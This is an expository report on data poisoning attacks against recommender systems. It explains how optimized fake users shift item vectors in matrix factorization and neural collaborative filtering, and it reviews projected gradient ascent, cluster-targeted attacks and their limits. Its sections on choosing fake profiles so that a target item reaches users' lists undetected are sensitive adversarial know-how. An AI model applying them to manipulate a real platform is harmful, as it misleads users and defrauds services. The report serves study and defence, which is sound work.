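# Poisoning matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering with optimized fake users

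## What do these recommenders learn from, and what can a fake user change?

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films or products, a person will like, and shows that person a short list of the best guesses. The most common method, collaborative filtering, makes these predictions from the recorded behaviour of all users and needs no description of the items. Most services let anyone open an account, so some of that behaviour can come from people with something to sell. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker registers fake users, submits ratings from their accounts, and waits for the service to train its model on data that includes those ratings. Older papers call this "shilling" or "profile injection".

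In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) mention that Amazon had by 2004 found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another. Early attacks generated fake ratings by fixed rules. Since 2016, researchers have also used optimization to compute fake ratings, targeting one kind of model at a time. This report covers two of those kinds, matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering.

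### The matrix and its empty cells

The training data form a table with one row per user and one column per item. The cell $r_{ui}$ records what user $u$ did with item $i$, and nearly all cells are empty. The table below shows the scale of two datasets used in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020); its lower rows are calculated from the datasets' counts.

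| | Amazon Digital Music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 8,844 | 11,534 |
| Items | 15,442 | 25,229 |
| Ratings | 88,639 | 504,713 |
| Share of cells filled | 0.065% | 0.17% |
| Ratings per user | 10 | 44 |
| Ratings per item | 5.7 | 20 |
| Fake users at 0.3% of real users | 27 | 35 |
| Fake users at 5% of real users | 442 | 577 |

Much of the attacker's opportunity comes from how few ratings most items have. The ratings-per-item row shows that an average item on Amazon Digital Music has fewer than six, and most items have fewer than the average because a few popular ones collect a large part of the total. If 27 fake users all rate the same obscure album, they supply most of the model's data on that album.

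Cells can hold two sorts of data. Explicit feedback is a rating on a scale, such as one to five stars. Implicit feedback is a record that something happened, such as a click, a purchase or a song played. It is much easier to collect because services can log it automatically. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), the paper behind the neural models discussed below, was written for implicit feedback. But implicit feedback doesn't record dislike. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues give the example of web pages in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*. If a visitor paid less attention to page A than to page B, one can infer that they liked B more, but not that they disliked A.

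### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization (MF) gives each user $u$ a short vector $x_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $y_i$ of the same length $d$, and predicts the rating as their inner product, $\hat r_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i$. These are the latent vectors. Nobody decides what the coordinates stand for; training sets them. In the form that Fang and colleagues attack, training looks for the vectors that minimize

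$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of user-item pairs that have a rating. The left-hand sum is the squared error on those ratings. The right-hand part is a penalty on long vectors, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is no mere refinement. Fang and colleagues use $d = 64$, so an average Amazon Digital Music user has ten ratings and 64 coordinates to fit them with. Without a penalty, endless different vectors would match the ten ratings perfectly, and the predictions for the other 15,000 items would mean very little.

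After training, the system computes $\hat r_{ui}$ for every item the user has not yet rated and shows the $K$ items with the highest values, called the top-$K$ list. The attacker's goal is to get a target item into this list.

The objective has no way to tell whether a person stands behind an account, so a fake rating counts exactly as much as a real one. It also contains no term that joins one user's vector to another's. Fake users reach real users only through the item vectors that they share: the fake ratings move $y_i$, and the real users' predictions move with it. (For a single item vector the size of the move has a closed formula.)

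### Training on clicks

The same objective fails on implicit feedback. If every recorded entry is a 1 and the sum skips the empty cells, a model that predicts 1 for every user and item has almost no error but is useless. Training on implicit feedback therefore has to treat empty cells as weak evidence against an item.

Weighted MF does so directly. It sums over all cells, with a preference $p_{ui}$ of 1 where there was an interaction and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies each squared error by a weight:

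$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \text{penalty}.$$

The weight $c_{ui}$ grows with the number of engagements, so a song played forty times counts for more than one played once, and an empty cell counts for little. *Neural Autoregressive Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback* (2016) lists this weighting and negative sampling among the standard approaches. Negative sampling trains on only a sample of the empty cells so that they do not outweigh the few filled ones.

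Pairwise ranking drops the attempt to predict a value for each cell. Its best-known form is Bayesian personalized ranking, from *BPR* (2012), which takes triples of a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has interacted with, and an item $j$ that the user has not, and trains the model to score $i$ above $j$. As *Neural Collaborative Ranking* (2018) writes it, the loss is

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln \sigma\left(\hat x_{uij}\right) + \lambda\|\Theta\|^2, \qquad \hat x_{uij} = x_u^\top y_i - x_u^\top y_j \ \text{ for MF},$$

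where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\Theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. On a dataset the size of Amazon Digital Music there are about 1.4 billion such triples, so in practice training draws them at random.

The loss determines which real users the fake users compete with. With explicit ratings, a real user who has never rated the target item adds nothing to the loss for that item, so the fake users compete only with the few people who did rate it. With implicit feedback, every real user who ignored the item, about 8,800 of them in the music data, slightly lowers its predicted scores, and the fake interactions have to outweigh all of that. How much protection this gives depends on how heavily the loss weights the empty cells. The attacker also controls less with implicit feedback, because a fake user can choose which items to click, and perhaps how often, but can't assign scores.

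### Neural collaborative filtering

An inner product is a rigid way to combine two vectors because it treats every coordinate alike. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) replaces it with a neural network, and the best-known version, NeuMF, combines both approaches. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes the NeuMF structure it attacks. Each user and each item has two latent vectors, one for each of two branches. One branch multiplies its user and item vectors as MF does. The other joins its two vectors end to end and passes them through several network layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A single output layer then combines the last layers of both branches to produce the predicted score.

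Huang and colleagues say that the MF branch computes an inner product, while *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) describes it as multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate, with the output layer learning a weight for each product. Under the second description, plain MF is the special case in which all the weights are equal and there is no network branch. Unlike MF, the network branch gives the attacker no simple formula connecting a fake rating to an item's vector. Fake users still affect real users through shared parameters, but these now include the network's weights as well as the item vectors.

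### The attacker's problem

The attacker can only add rows to the matrix, and cannot change real users' ratings or the training procedure. The usual goal is to promote a target item, though some attackers want to demote a competitor's item or make the recommendations worse in general. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute that last goal mostly to rival platforms. Huang and colleagues leave out demotion, reasoning that an attacker can achieve it by promoting other items.

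For promotion, Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues state nearly the same problem. The attacker controls $m$ fake users. Each rates the target item $t$ and at most $n$ others, the filler items, on the site's own scale:

$$\max\ \mathrm{HR}_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r_v\|_0 \le n+1, \quad r_{vi} \in \{0, 1, \dots, r_{\max}\} \quad \text{for every fake user } v.$$

Here $r_v$ is the fake user's row, $\|r_v\|_0$ counts its non-zero entries, and in Huang and colleagues' version a 0 means "not rated". The target gets $r_{\max}$, which is five stars on most sites, so the attacker can only vary the fillers. The number of fillers is limited because real users rate few items and an account with thousands of ratings is easy to spot. Fang and colleagues set $n = 20$ by default, which is twice the number of items the average real user rates in the music data but less than half the Yelp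 average.

On Amazon Digital Music, there are more than $10^{65}$ ways to choose 20 filler items for a single fake user, even before assigning them scores. To find out how well one choice works, the attacker would have to train the recommender on it. Fang and colleagues class this optimization problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all its instances in reasonable time, and every attack in this literature approximates the solution.

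### Measuring success, and the size of the attack

The attacker maximizes the hit ratio, HR@$K$, which is the share of real users whose top-$K$ list contains the target item. Before any attack, Fang and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 0.0017 for ten randomly chosen targets in the music data, or about 15 of the 8,844 users. Each user's list has ten places, so the average HR@10 over all items must be 10 divided by the number of items, or about 0.0006 on this dataset.

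Earlier studies often measured how far an attack shifted the predicted rating. Lam and Riedl argued against this because a change in the prediction for the 500th item on a list makes no difference to a user who reads ten, and moving a prediction from 2 to 3 stars matters far less than moving one from 4 to 5. In 137,991 searches of recommendation lists on MovieLens, their own film recommender, they found that the median search ended within the first 40 items. They therefore measured the expected number of target items in a top-40 list, which is closely related to the hit ratio.

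The fake-user fraction, which papers call "attack size", is the number of fake users divided by the number of real ones, so 3 percent on the music data is 265 accounts. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, already define it as a percentage of the user count before the attack.

The fake-user fraction is slightly misleading because the training objective is computed over ratings, not accounts. On Amazon Digital Music, a fraction of 3 percent means 265 fake users with 21 ratings each, who add about 5,600 ratings, or 6.3 percent of the real total. On Yelp, where real users are more active, the same fraction adds only 1.4 percent. The gap is much wider in the oldest experiments. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones, or 0.3 to 1.3 percent, but each fake user rated all 3,404 films. The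 100 accounts together supplied about a third as many ratings as all the real users. Comparing attacks at equal fake-user fractions is fair only if the number of filler items per fake user is also equal.

### What the attacker knows

Under full knowledge, the attacker has all the ratings and knows the type of model the service uses and its settings, such as the vector length $d$ and the penalty constant $\lambda$. Fang and colleagues treat this as the worst case. Access to the ratings is more plausible than access to the rest. Huang and colleagues point out that sites such as Amazon and Yelp publish users' ratings, so a crawler can collect them.

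Partial knowledge is anything less than that, and the papers test different versions of it. In Fang and colleagues' version, the attacker knows that the victim model, the one the service trains, is MF, but does not know $d$ and sees only some of the ratings. Fang and colleagues choose the visible ratings by starting from the target item and working outwards through the people who rated it, the other items those people rated, and so on. This favors the attacker, since the ratings nearest the target are presumably the most useful. Huang and colleagues test an attacker who sees only 30 percent of the ratings and, in a separate setting, one who does not know the neural network's architecture. The second attacker has to guess an architecture, train a surrogate model with it, compute the fake ratings against the surrogate, and hope that they also work on the victim model.

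### Attacks by recipe

Long before attackers optimized fake users, they created them with simple rules that ignore the victim model. Burke and colleagues credit O'Mahony and colleagues with the pioneering study, in which fake users were copies of real ones with a high rating for the target item added. Copying guarantees a realistic profile but requires the attacker to have real users' full rating records, while later rules require less data.

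In Lam and Riedl's version of the random attack, a fake user gives the target films the maximum rating and every other film a rating drawn from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, the values for their whole dataset. An attacker could estimate both values from a small sample. The average attack keeps the standard deviation of 1.1 but centres each draw on that film's own mean rating, so the attacker needs one number per film. MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database both displayed these averages.

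In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues describe the bandwagon attack as a random attack in which the fake user also gives the maximum rating to a few items that a great many people have rated. Rating current best-sellers gives the fake user something in common with almost every real user. The attacker needs no data from the system, since anyone can find out what the best-sellers are.

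All three recipes were designed for a different kind of recommender. Lam and Riedl, like Mobasher and colleagues, tested neighbourhood methods. The user-based form finds the 20 or so users most similar to a given person and averages their opinions, so a fake user has influence only if it resembles real ones. This is why the recipes try hard to make the ratings plausible. It is also why Lam and Riedl had their fake users rate every film, since the algorithm discounted any similarity based on few shared items.

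MF has no such lookup. A fake user's resemblance to real people enters its objective only indirectly, through where training places the fake user's vector. The recipes still have some effect on MF, because a five-star rating of the target enters the target's column whatever else the account does, but the size of that effect has to be measured. The recipes do not select fillers based on how they change the vectors that determine who sees the item.

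## How do fake ratings move an item's latent vector?

Suppose training has already settled every user's vector, and only the target item's vector $y_t$ remains to find. Every term of the MF objective without $y_t$ in it is then a constant, and what remains is a small regression over the people who rated the target:

$$\sum_{u\in R_t}\left(r_{ut}-x_u^\top y_t\right)^2+\lambda\|y_t\|^2,$$

where $R_t$ is the set of everyone who rated it, real or fake. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in closed form:

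$$y_t=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\in R_t}x_ux_u^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{u\in R_t}r_{ut}\,x_u .$$

Alternating least squares, a popular training method, only repeats this step, solving for every item with the users fixed and then for every user with the items fixed. The formula also holds for any other training run that has converged, using the final user vectors. It becomes an approximation when we compare a clean run with a poisoned run and assume that the real users' vectors are the same in both. This assumption is milder than it looks, because a fake rating of the target directly disturbs only the real users who rated the target, and the system won't recommend the item to them anyway. Other real users' vectors move only if the items they rated move, which is a side effect of the fillers.

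Two facts about a fake user enter the formula: its rating of the target and its own vector. The rating sits at the maximum, so the attacker can vary only the direction and length of the vector. The fillers determine both, through the mirror image of the same formula:

$$x_v=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i}y_iy_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i}r_{vi}\,y_i ,$$

where the sums run over the items that fake user $v$ rated.

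### Two taste groups

Suppose, for example, that the vectors have two coordinates and the real users fall into two groups, A with vector $(1,0)$ and B with vector $(0,1)$. Let $\lambda=1$ and centre the ratings on zero, so that 2 is the top rating and 0.2 is lukewarm. If two users from each group have rated the target 0.2, the matrix in the formula is $3I$, the sum on the right is $(0.4, 0.4)$, and the target's vector is $(0.133, 0.133)$. The predicted rating for the target is then 0.133 for every real user.

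The attacker has four fake users, each of whom gives the target a rating of 2. A fake user gets the vector $(1,0)$ if it also gives a 2 to one filler with that vector, since $2/(1+1)=1$, ignoring the small effect of its rating of the target. A fake user who gives a 2 to one such filler from each group ends up at $(1,1)$.

| Vectors of the four fake users | Target's vector | Reached if a place on the list needs 1.0 | Reached if it needs 0.8 |
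|---|---|---|---|
| No fake users | (0.133, 0.133) | nobody | nobody |
| All four at (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.133) | group A | group A |
| Two at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) | (0.88, 0.88) | nobody | everyone |
| All four at (1, 1) | (0.764, 0.764) | nobody | nobody |

If an item needs a score of 1.0 to enter the top-$K$ list, concentrating on group A is the only plan in the table that works, and it works only on group A. If it needs 0.8, splitting the fake users between the groups doubles the number of people reached. The four accounts in the last row reach nobody at either threshold, even though they rate twice as many fillers as the others and have something in common with every real user, much as the bandwagon recipe prescribes. The predicted rating for a fake user at $(1,1)$ is the sum of the target's two coordinates, so a target at $(1,1)$ already fits a rating of 2 exactly, and training does not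 push either coordinate past 1. For a fake user at $(1,0)$, the predicted rating is the first coordinate alone, so training pushes that coordinate up to 2.

The length of the fake users' vectors also matters, and longer isn't always better. With all four fake users pointing at A, the A score is 1.1 at length 0.5, peaks at a length of about 0.82, and falls from 1.2 at length 1 to 0.86 at length 2. It falls because, when the fake vectors are long, a short item vector is enough to produce a rating of 2.

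### Ratings that are already there

Suppose that 200 A users, rather than two, have already rated the target 0.2. The A score before the attack is $40/201=0.199$. The four fake users at $(1,0)$ raise it to $48/205=0.234$, whereas with two real A raters they raised it from 0.133 to 1.2. In this direction the score is a weighted average. The real raters contribute 0.2 with weight 200, the fake users contribute 2 with weight 4, and the penalty has the same effect as one extra rating of zero. To reach a score of 1.0, the attacker needs 3 fake users when there are 2 real A raters and 161 when there are 200.

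This is why we should expect unpopular items to be easier to push, with two qualifications. First, the number of real ratings matters, not their content, so a well-loved item is as hard to move as a lukewarm one with the same number of ratings, though it may not need moving. Second, an item can be popular overall and still be easy to push for one group of users, because only some ratings make it harder to move. If the target has 200 lukewarm raters from group B and the same two from group A, the four fake users at $(1,0)$ still lift the A score to 1.2, because the B raters sit in a direction that the fake users don't use.

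Real systems can leave many more directions unconstrained by real ratings. Fang and colleagues use 64 coordinates. If an item has six ratings, about the average on Amazon Digital Music, its real raters' vectors span at most six directions, and only the penalty $\lambda$ constrains the item's vector in the other 58 or more. This helps the attacker only to the extent that the vectors of the real users they want to reach have components in those directions.

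Choosing the filler items is therefore an optimization problem even in this small setting. The best vectors for the fake users depend on the vectors of the target's existing raters, the vectors of the users the attacker wants to reach, and the score the target needs to enter each of those users' lists, which is the score of the last item on the list. For example, with 200 existing A raters, the best length for the four fake users' vectors is about 3.7 instead of 0.82. The attacker also can't set these vectors directly. He can only choose which items to rate and give each a whole number of stars, and training turns those ratings into vectors. To improve the ratings step by step, he needs the derivatives of the item vectors with respect to each rating.

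### Fake users aimed at one cluster

Two researchers at Trinity College Dublin worked out the general version of the example and tested it. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, start from the observation that users tend to fall into a few clusters of taste, and study an attacker who wants to promote an item to one of them. Their first theorem gives the shift in the item's vector as a product: the number $m$ of fake ratings, times a scalar $K$, times the inverse of the matrix that the raters build up, times the vector of the target cluster. One can get an expression of this shape by solving the item formula with and without the fake users. If all $m$ of them have the vector $x_f$ and give the rating $r_f$, then

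$$y_t'-y_t=m\,K\,M^{-1}x_f,\qquad K=\frac{r_f-x_f^\top y_t}{1+m\,x_f^\top M^{-1}x_f},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{real } u\in R_t}x_ux_u^\top .$$

The numerator of $K$ is the gap between the fake rating and the item's existing score with this kind of user, so a fake five-star rating has little effect on an item that already scores high with the cluster. Because of the denominator, each additional fake user has less effect than the last. In the two-group example, the four fake users at $(1,0)$ close four sevenths of the gap when two A users have rated the target, and 2 percent of it when 200 have.

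The existing ratings affect the shift through $M^{-1}$, which is small in directions where many real raters' vectors lie. By the second theorem, only true ratings from the target cluster guarantee that an item is protected. Ratings from other clusters may help if their tastes overlap with the target cluster's, but this isn't guaranteed. Overlap also makes it harder for an attacker to target one cluster precisely, because $M^{-1}x_f$ then has a component along the neighbouring clusters' vectors and the item enters their lists as well.

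Shams and Leith tested this on MovieLens-100K (100,000 film ratings) and a subset of ratings from the book site Goodreads, with the larger MovieLens-1M in an appendix. They used four clusters of 250 users and latent vectors of length 10. Most runs add 100 fake ratings of the target item, so fake users make up about 10 percent of users and are equal in number to 40 percent of the cluster they target. This is a large attack, since 10 percent would mean 884 accounts on Amazon Digital Music. The experiments are good support for the account of which factors matter, but weaker support for the idea that a small attacker could exploit them.

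Their follow-up, *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), extends the update to fake users with any mix of vectors, mainly to detect attacks from the way an item's vector moves. It also finds that an item's vector settles after about 100 true ratings, and that fake-user fractions below 1 percent barely shift it.

The figure of 100 fits the formula well. The 1 percent is harder to carry over to other data, because the formula uses the number of fake ratings of the target relative to the number of real ones, not the fraction of fake users. MovieLens-1M, a dense film dataset, has about 6,000 users and, after filtering, over 200 ratings per film, so 1 percent fake users adds 60 fake ratings to the more than 200 real ones on an average film. On Amazon Digital Music, only 0.3 percent fake users adds 27 fake ratings to six real ones. The formula predicts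 a large shift there, but whether it produces hits depends on how far below the recommendation list the item starts.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a cruder model of dilution to prove a result about a defence. The modelled recommender has a single item, whose vector starts out as the average of its raters' vectors, each multiplied by a rating of $+1$ or $-1$. With $n$ real and $n'$ fake raters, the real users' contribution shrinks by the factor $n/(n+n')$ and the fake users supply the rest. Many real raters still outweigh a few fake ones, but in an average every real rater dilutes the attack, whatever their taste. In the case of 200 B raters, averaging gives an A score of 0.04 after the attack, while the regression formula gives 1.2. A longer fake vector also always moves an average further,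 so the proof has to assume a bound on its size. Results from the averaging model probably overstate how well an item's general popularity protects it.

### When the data are clicks

With implicit feedback the case for unpopular items gets weaker. Weighted MF has a closed form too, but its sums run over all users, including those who ignored the item:

$$y_t=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u}c_{ut}\,x_ux_u^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{u}c_{ut}\,p_{ut}\,x_u .$$

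Suppose 200 A users have never clicked the target, and each of those empty cells has a weight of 0.1. Four fake users at $(1,0)$ click it, each with weight 1. Without the empty cells, the target's A score would be $4/5=0.8$. The empty cells add 20 to the denominator and lower the score to $4/25=0.16$, while an item that half of group A has clicked scores 0.9. An obscure item lacks the real clicks that would have raised its score. Fake users still move its vector much more than they move a popular item's, but it has to move further to reach a competitive score.

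Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this at very small scale in *IndirectAD*, where they attacked three implicit-feedback models, including weighted MF, with fake users equal to 0.05 or 0.1 percent of the user base. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, 0.1 percent came to ten accounts. The average book had about eight interactions, and the targets were mostly somewhat more popular, between the 75th and 95th percentile. An existing attack that promotes the target directly didn't get it into a single top-20 list under weighted MF, and direct promotion hardly worked even for items in the less popular half of the catalogue. So a low rating count isn't enough to make an item easy to promote, at least with this few accounts.

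Their remedy is to have the fake users also click a second item, a "trigger" that is easier to promote to the targeted users. They choose it by simulating one round of attack on each candidate and keeping the one whose promotion loss falls most. In the item formula, the trigger is a filler that the attacker also promotes. With it, the hit ratio on the books data rose from zero to 1.14 percent of the targeted users. The percentages in those results are all multiples of 0.0952, which suggests that there were about 1,050 targeted users and that the gain was 12 people.

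### Which real users are within reach

The two-group example had one threshold for everyone, but real users differ in how many fake accounts it takes to reach them. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this difference to how similar the target item is to the items each person already likes, and builds an attack on it. An attacker who has a surrogate model assigns the same number of fake users to every targeted person, trains the surrogate about ten times with different random seeds, and counts how often the target item appears in each person's recommendations. Repeating this with larger numbers of fake users gives a curve for each person. Dynamic programming then divides the limited supply of fake accounts among the targeted people to maximize the expected total number of hits. The choice in the example between concentrating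 on A and splitting between A and B is the same problem with two customers.

One method that needs no surrogate model counts three-step paths from a person to an item they liked, to another user who liked the same item, and then to the target item. The more such paths there are, the closer the target's raters lie to that person, and the higher the score MF should predict. The reported rank correlation between path count and MF score is 0.9998, with a p-value of $6\times10^{-86}$. These values imply a sample of about fifty points, far fewer than the number of user-item pairs in any of these datasets, so the points are presumably averages over groups of pairs. The path count is probably a less accurate guide to the score for a single user.

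## How are fake ratings computed by projected gradient ascent?

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to compute the effect of each fake rating on the trained item vectors. Later attacks on MF either build on this method or use it as a baseline.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge. They defend this with Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a security analysis should assume the adversary knows how the system works. NeurIPS (2016) published six reviewers' reports alongside the paper. Three of the reviewers thought the assumption was too strong, while a fourth accepted it because the worst case bounds the average case.

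### A training run inside the objective

Suppose the attacker adds fake users equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the real ones. Each may rate at most $B$ items, and every rating must lie between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. Write $F$ for the table of fake ratings and $\theta$ for all the latent vectors that training produces. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_F\ U\big(\theta^*(F)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(F)=\arg\min_\theta\ L(\theta;\ \text{real ratings},\,F),$$

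where $L$ is the MF training objective and the utility $U$ measures how well the outcome suits the attacker. This is a bilevel problem: the objective of one optimization depends on the solution of another, here the training of the recommender. Researchers still state the problem in this nested form. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), for example, a surrogate model takes the victim's place in the inner training run.

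Li and colleagues define three utilities. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the whole system useless. The utility is the total squared change in the predictions for all cells that real users left empty,

$$U_{\text{av}}=\sum_{(u,j)\ \text{empty}}\left(\hat r_{uj}-\bar r_{uj}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r_{uj}$ is the prediction without the attack. This measures how far predictions move, not how wrong they become, so a change that happened to make them more accurate would count just as much.

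In an integrity attack, the attacker cares about a chosen set $J$ of items and gives each a weight $w_j$, positive to promote it and negative to demote it:

$$U_{\text{in}}=\sum_{u}\sum_{j\in J}w_j\,\hat r_{uj}.$$

The hybrid utility is $\mu_1U_{\text{av}}+\mu_2U_{\text{in}}$. A negative $\mu_1$ penalizes every change to a prediction, so the attacker promotes the target while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible, to make the operator less likely to notice. Li and colleagues call this leaving a "light trace".

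The integrity utility is a sum of predicted ratings and does not measure whether the target reaches anyone's list. In the two-group example with groups of equal size, the target's average score over all real users is 0.67 if all four fake users have the vector $(1,0)$, 0.88 if they split between the groups, and 0.76 if all four sit at $(1,1)$. An attacker who maximizes the sum will therefore choose the split. But if an item needs a score of 1.0 to enter a list, the split puts the target on nobody's list, while placing all four fake users at $(1,0)$ puts it on the list of everyone in group A, despite giving the lowest average.

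Fang and colleagues similarly criticize the attack for not targeting top-$K$ lists, which they say makes it do poorly against recommenders that produce them. They describe its goal as manipulating the predictions for all missing entries, which fits the availability utility but not the integrity one.

### The loop

Projected gradient ascent (PGA) starts from random fake users and improves them in rounds:

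1. Draw $B$ items at random for each fake user and give each item a random rating.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
3. Compute the gradient of $U$ with respect to every fake rating.
4. Move each rating a small step in the direction of its gradient.
5. Cut any rating that has left the range back to $-\Lambda$ or $\Lambda$, and return to step 2 until the ratings stop changing.

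Step 5 is the projection. Strictly, it should return the table to the nearest one that satisfies all the attacker's limits, including the limit of $B$ items per fake user. That limit makes the set of allowed tables non-convex, because the midpoint between two allowed profiles can contain up to $2B$ items. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing each fake user's items at random and keeping them fixed. Only the range limit then remains, and clipping enforces it.

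The drawback is that the attacker no longer optimizes which fillers to use. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that choosing them at random might severely harm the result, since an attacker would presumably prefer particular items. The reviewer also wanted an analysis of whether the loop converges. MF training can end in different solutions from different starting points, so the utility isn't guaranteed to rise from round to round.

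The loop also takes a lot of computation because every round includes a full training run, on 20 million ratings in the main experiment. The ratings it produces are real numbers, such as 1.37, and the published algorithm has no step that rounds them to values a site would accept.

### The gradient

Step 3 is the difficult one, because no formula expresses the trained vectors directly in terms of the fake ratings. The way around this is to use conditions that the vectors must satisfy once training has finished: at a minimum, the derivative of the training objective with respect to every vector is zero. For item $j$ this condition is the item formula, which can be written as

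$$A_j\,y_j=\sum_{u\in R_j}r_{uj}\,x_u,\qquad A_j=\lambda I+\sum_{u\in R_j}x_ux_u^\top .$$

Now treat all the user vectors as constants. The rating $r_{vj}$ that fake user $v$ gives to item $j$ appears only once, on the right, multiplied by $x_v$. Differentiating with respect to it gives

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial r_{vj}}=A_j^{-1}x_v .$$

Real user $u$'s predicted rating for item $j$ is $x_u^\top y_j$, so raising fake user $v$'s rating of that item by one point changes the prediction by $x_u^\top A_j^{-1}x_v$. The attacker then uses the chain rule to find the derivative of $U$ with respect to the fake rating, multiplying this change by the derivative of $U$ with respect to the prediction and summing over all real users.

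In the two-group example with all four fake users at $(1,0)$, the entry of $A_t$ in group A's direction is 7, the sum of 1 from the penalty, 2 from the real A raters and 4 from the fake users. One extra rating point from one fake user therefore adds $1/7$, or about 0.143, to the target's score with every A user and nothing to its score with the B users. The item formula gives the same change. If one of the four fake users rates the target 1 instead of 2, the target's score with A users falls from 1.2 to 1.057.

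### What the gradient leaves out

The formula is cheap because it treats several things as constant that really do change when a fake rating changes.

Li and colleagues set the derivative of the real users' vectors with respect to the fake ratings to zero, reasoning that the real ratings don't depend on the fake ones. But the real users' vectors do depend on the fake ratings, because training fits them to item vectors that the fake users have changed. The item formula relied on the same assumption, which probably does little harm when the goal is to promote an item.

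The fake user's own vector $x_v$ matters more. It depends on every rating that the fake user gives, and Li and colleagues do derive how it responds:

$$\frac{\partial x_v}{\partial r_{vj}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i y_iy_i^\top\Big)^{-1}y_j,$$

where the sum runs over the items that $v$ rated. But this derivative never affects the result. The utilities contain only real users' predictions, so $x_v$ does not appear in them, and the chain rule multiplies the derivative by zero. The fake user's vector influences real users only through the item formula, where it appears both in $A_j$ and in the sum on the right. In that formula, Li and colleagues treat it as a constant.

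The derivative of $y_t$ with respect to a rating of any other item is therefore zero in these equations, which omits an indirect effect. Changing a filler rating moves the fake user's vector, which changes that user's pull on every item it rated, including the target.

An exact derivative would have to account for all the vectors changing at once. On Amazon Digital Music, with 24,286 users and items in total and 64 coordinates each, this requires solving a linear system with about 1.55 million unknowns. The approximation instead uses a separate system of 64 unknowns for each item.

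Li and colleagues' gradient includes $\partial y_j/\partial r_{vj}$, so it accounts for some of the trained parameters' dependence on the fake data. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) therefore overstate the problem in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* when they write that all earlier optimized attacks, including this one, completely ignored that dependence. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the shortcut more precisely, as a gradient that holds both the real and the fake users' vectors constant. In most of their tests on other recommenders, fake users computed with this shortcut did much worse than those computed by differentiating through training.

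### Why the fillers stay random

Put the integrity utility for a single target $t$ into the chain rule, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial U_{\text{in}}}{\partial r_{vj}}=\begin{cases} w_t\left(\sum_u x_u\right)^{\!\top}A_t^{-1}x_v & \text{if } j=t,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{for every filler.}\end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues don't say so, but their equations imply that the fillers receive no gradient when the attacker only wants to promote an item. The fillers start as random items with random ratings, and neither the items nor the ratings change in any round. Retraining updates the fake users' vectors each time, but the fillers' gradient stays zero. The optimization therefore changes only each fake user's rating of the target.

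With the user vectors held constant, the target's vector is a linear function of $r_{vt}$, so the gradient with respect to $r_{vt}$ doesn't depend on its current value. PGA therefore moves the rating to one end of its range. The gradient is negative for a fake user whose vector points away from most real users, so PGA pushes that user's rating to the bottom instead of the top, where one would usually expect it. This makes sense when ratings centre on zero. In the two-group example, a fake user at $(-1,0)$ who gives the target a $-2$ has the same effect on the item formula as one at $(1,0)$ who gives it a 2. Both raise the item's predicted rating for group A.

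The example also shows that the missing path can keep PGA from finding a better attack. Suppose all four fake users sit at $(1,1)$ because each gave a 2 to one filler from group A and one from group B. The target's average score is then 0.764. If two of them lowered their B filler to a neutral 0 and the other two did the same with their A filler, the fake users would split between the groups and the average would rise to 0.88. Even lowering one of the eight filler ratings from 2 to 1 raises the average to 0.778. PGA never makes this change because its gradient is zero for all eight ratings.

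The algorithm also draws each fake user's items uniformly at random, with no step that adds the target. With 25 items drawn from 27,000 films, each fake user has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of rating the target. A fake user who doesn't rate it has nothing that the promotion gradient can improve, so any working implementation has to add the target.

Under the other utilities, each filler rating has its own gradient. An availability attack counts the predictions for every item, so this gradient pushes the filler item's predictions further from their clean values, in whichever direction the random starting ratings have already moved them. When the attacker wants to leave a light trace, the same term has the opposite sign, so PGA adjusts the fillers to undo the disturbance they cause. The fillers then help conceal the attack, and promotion still depends on the target item's rating alone.

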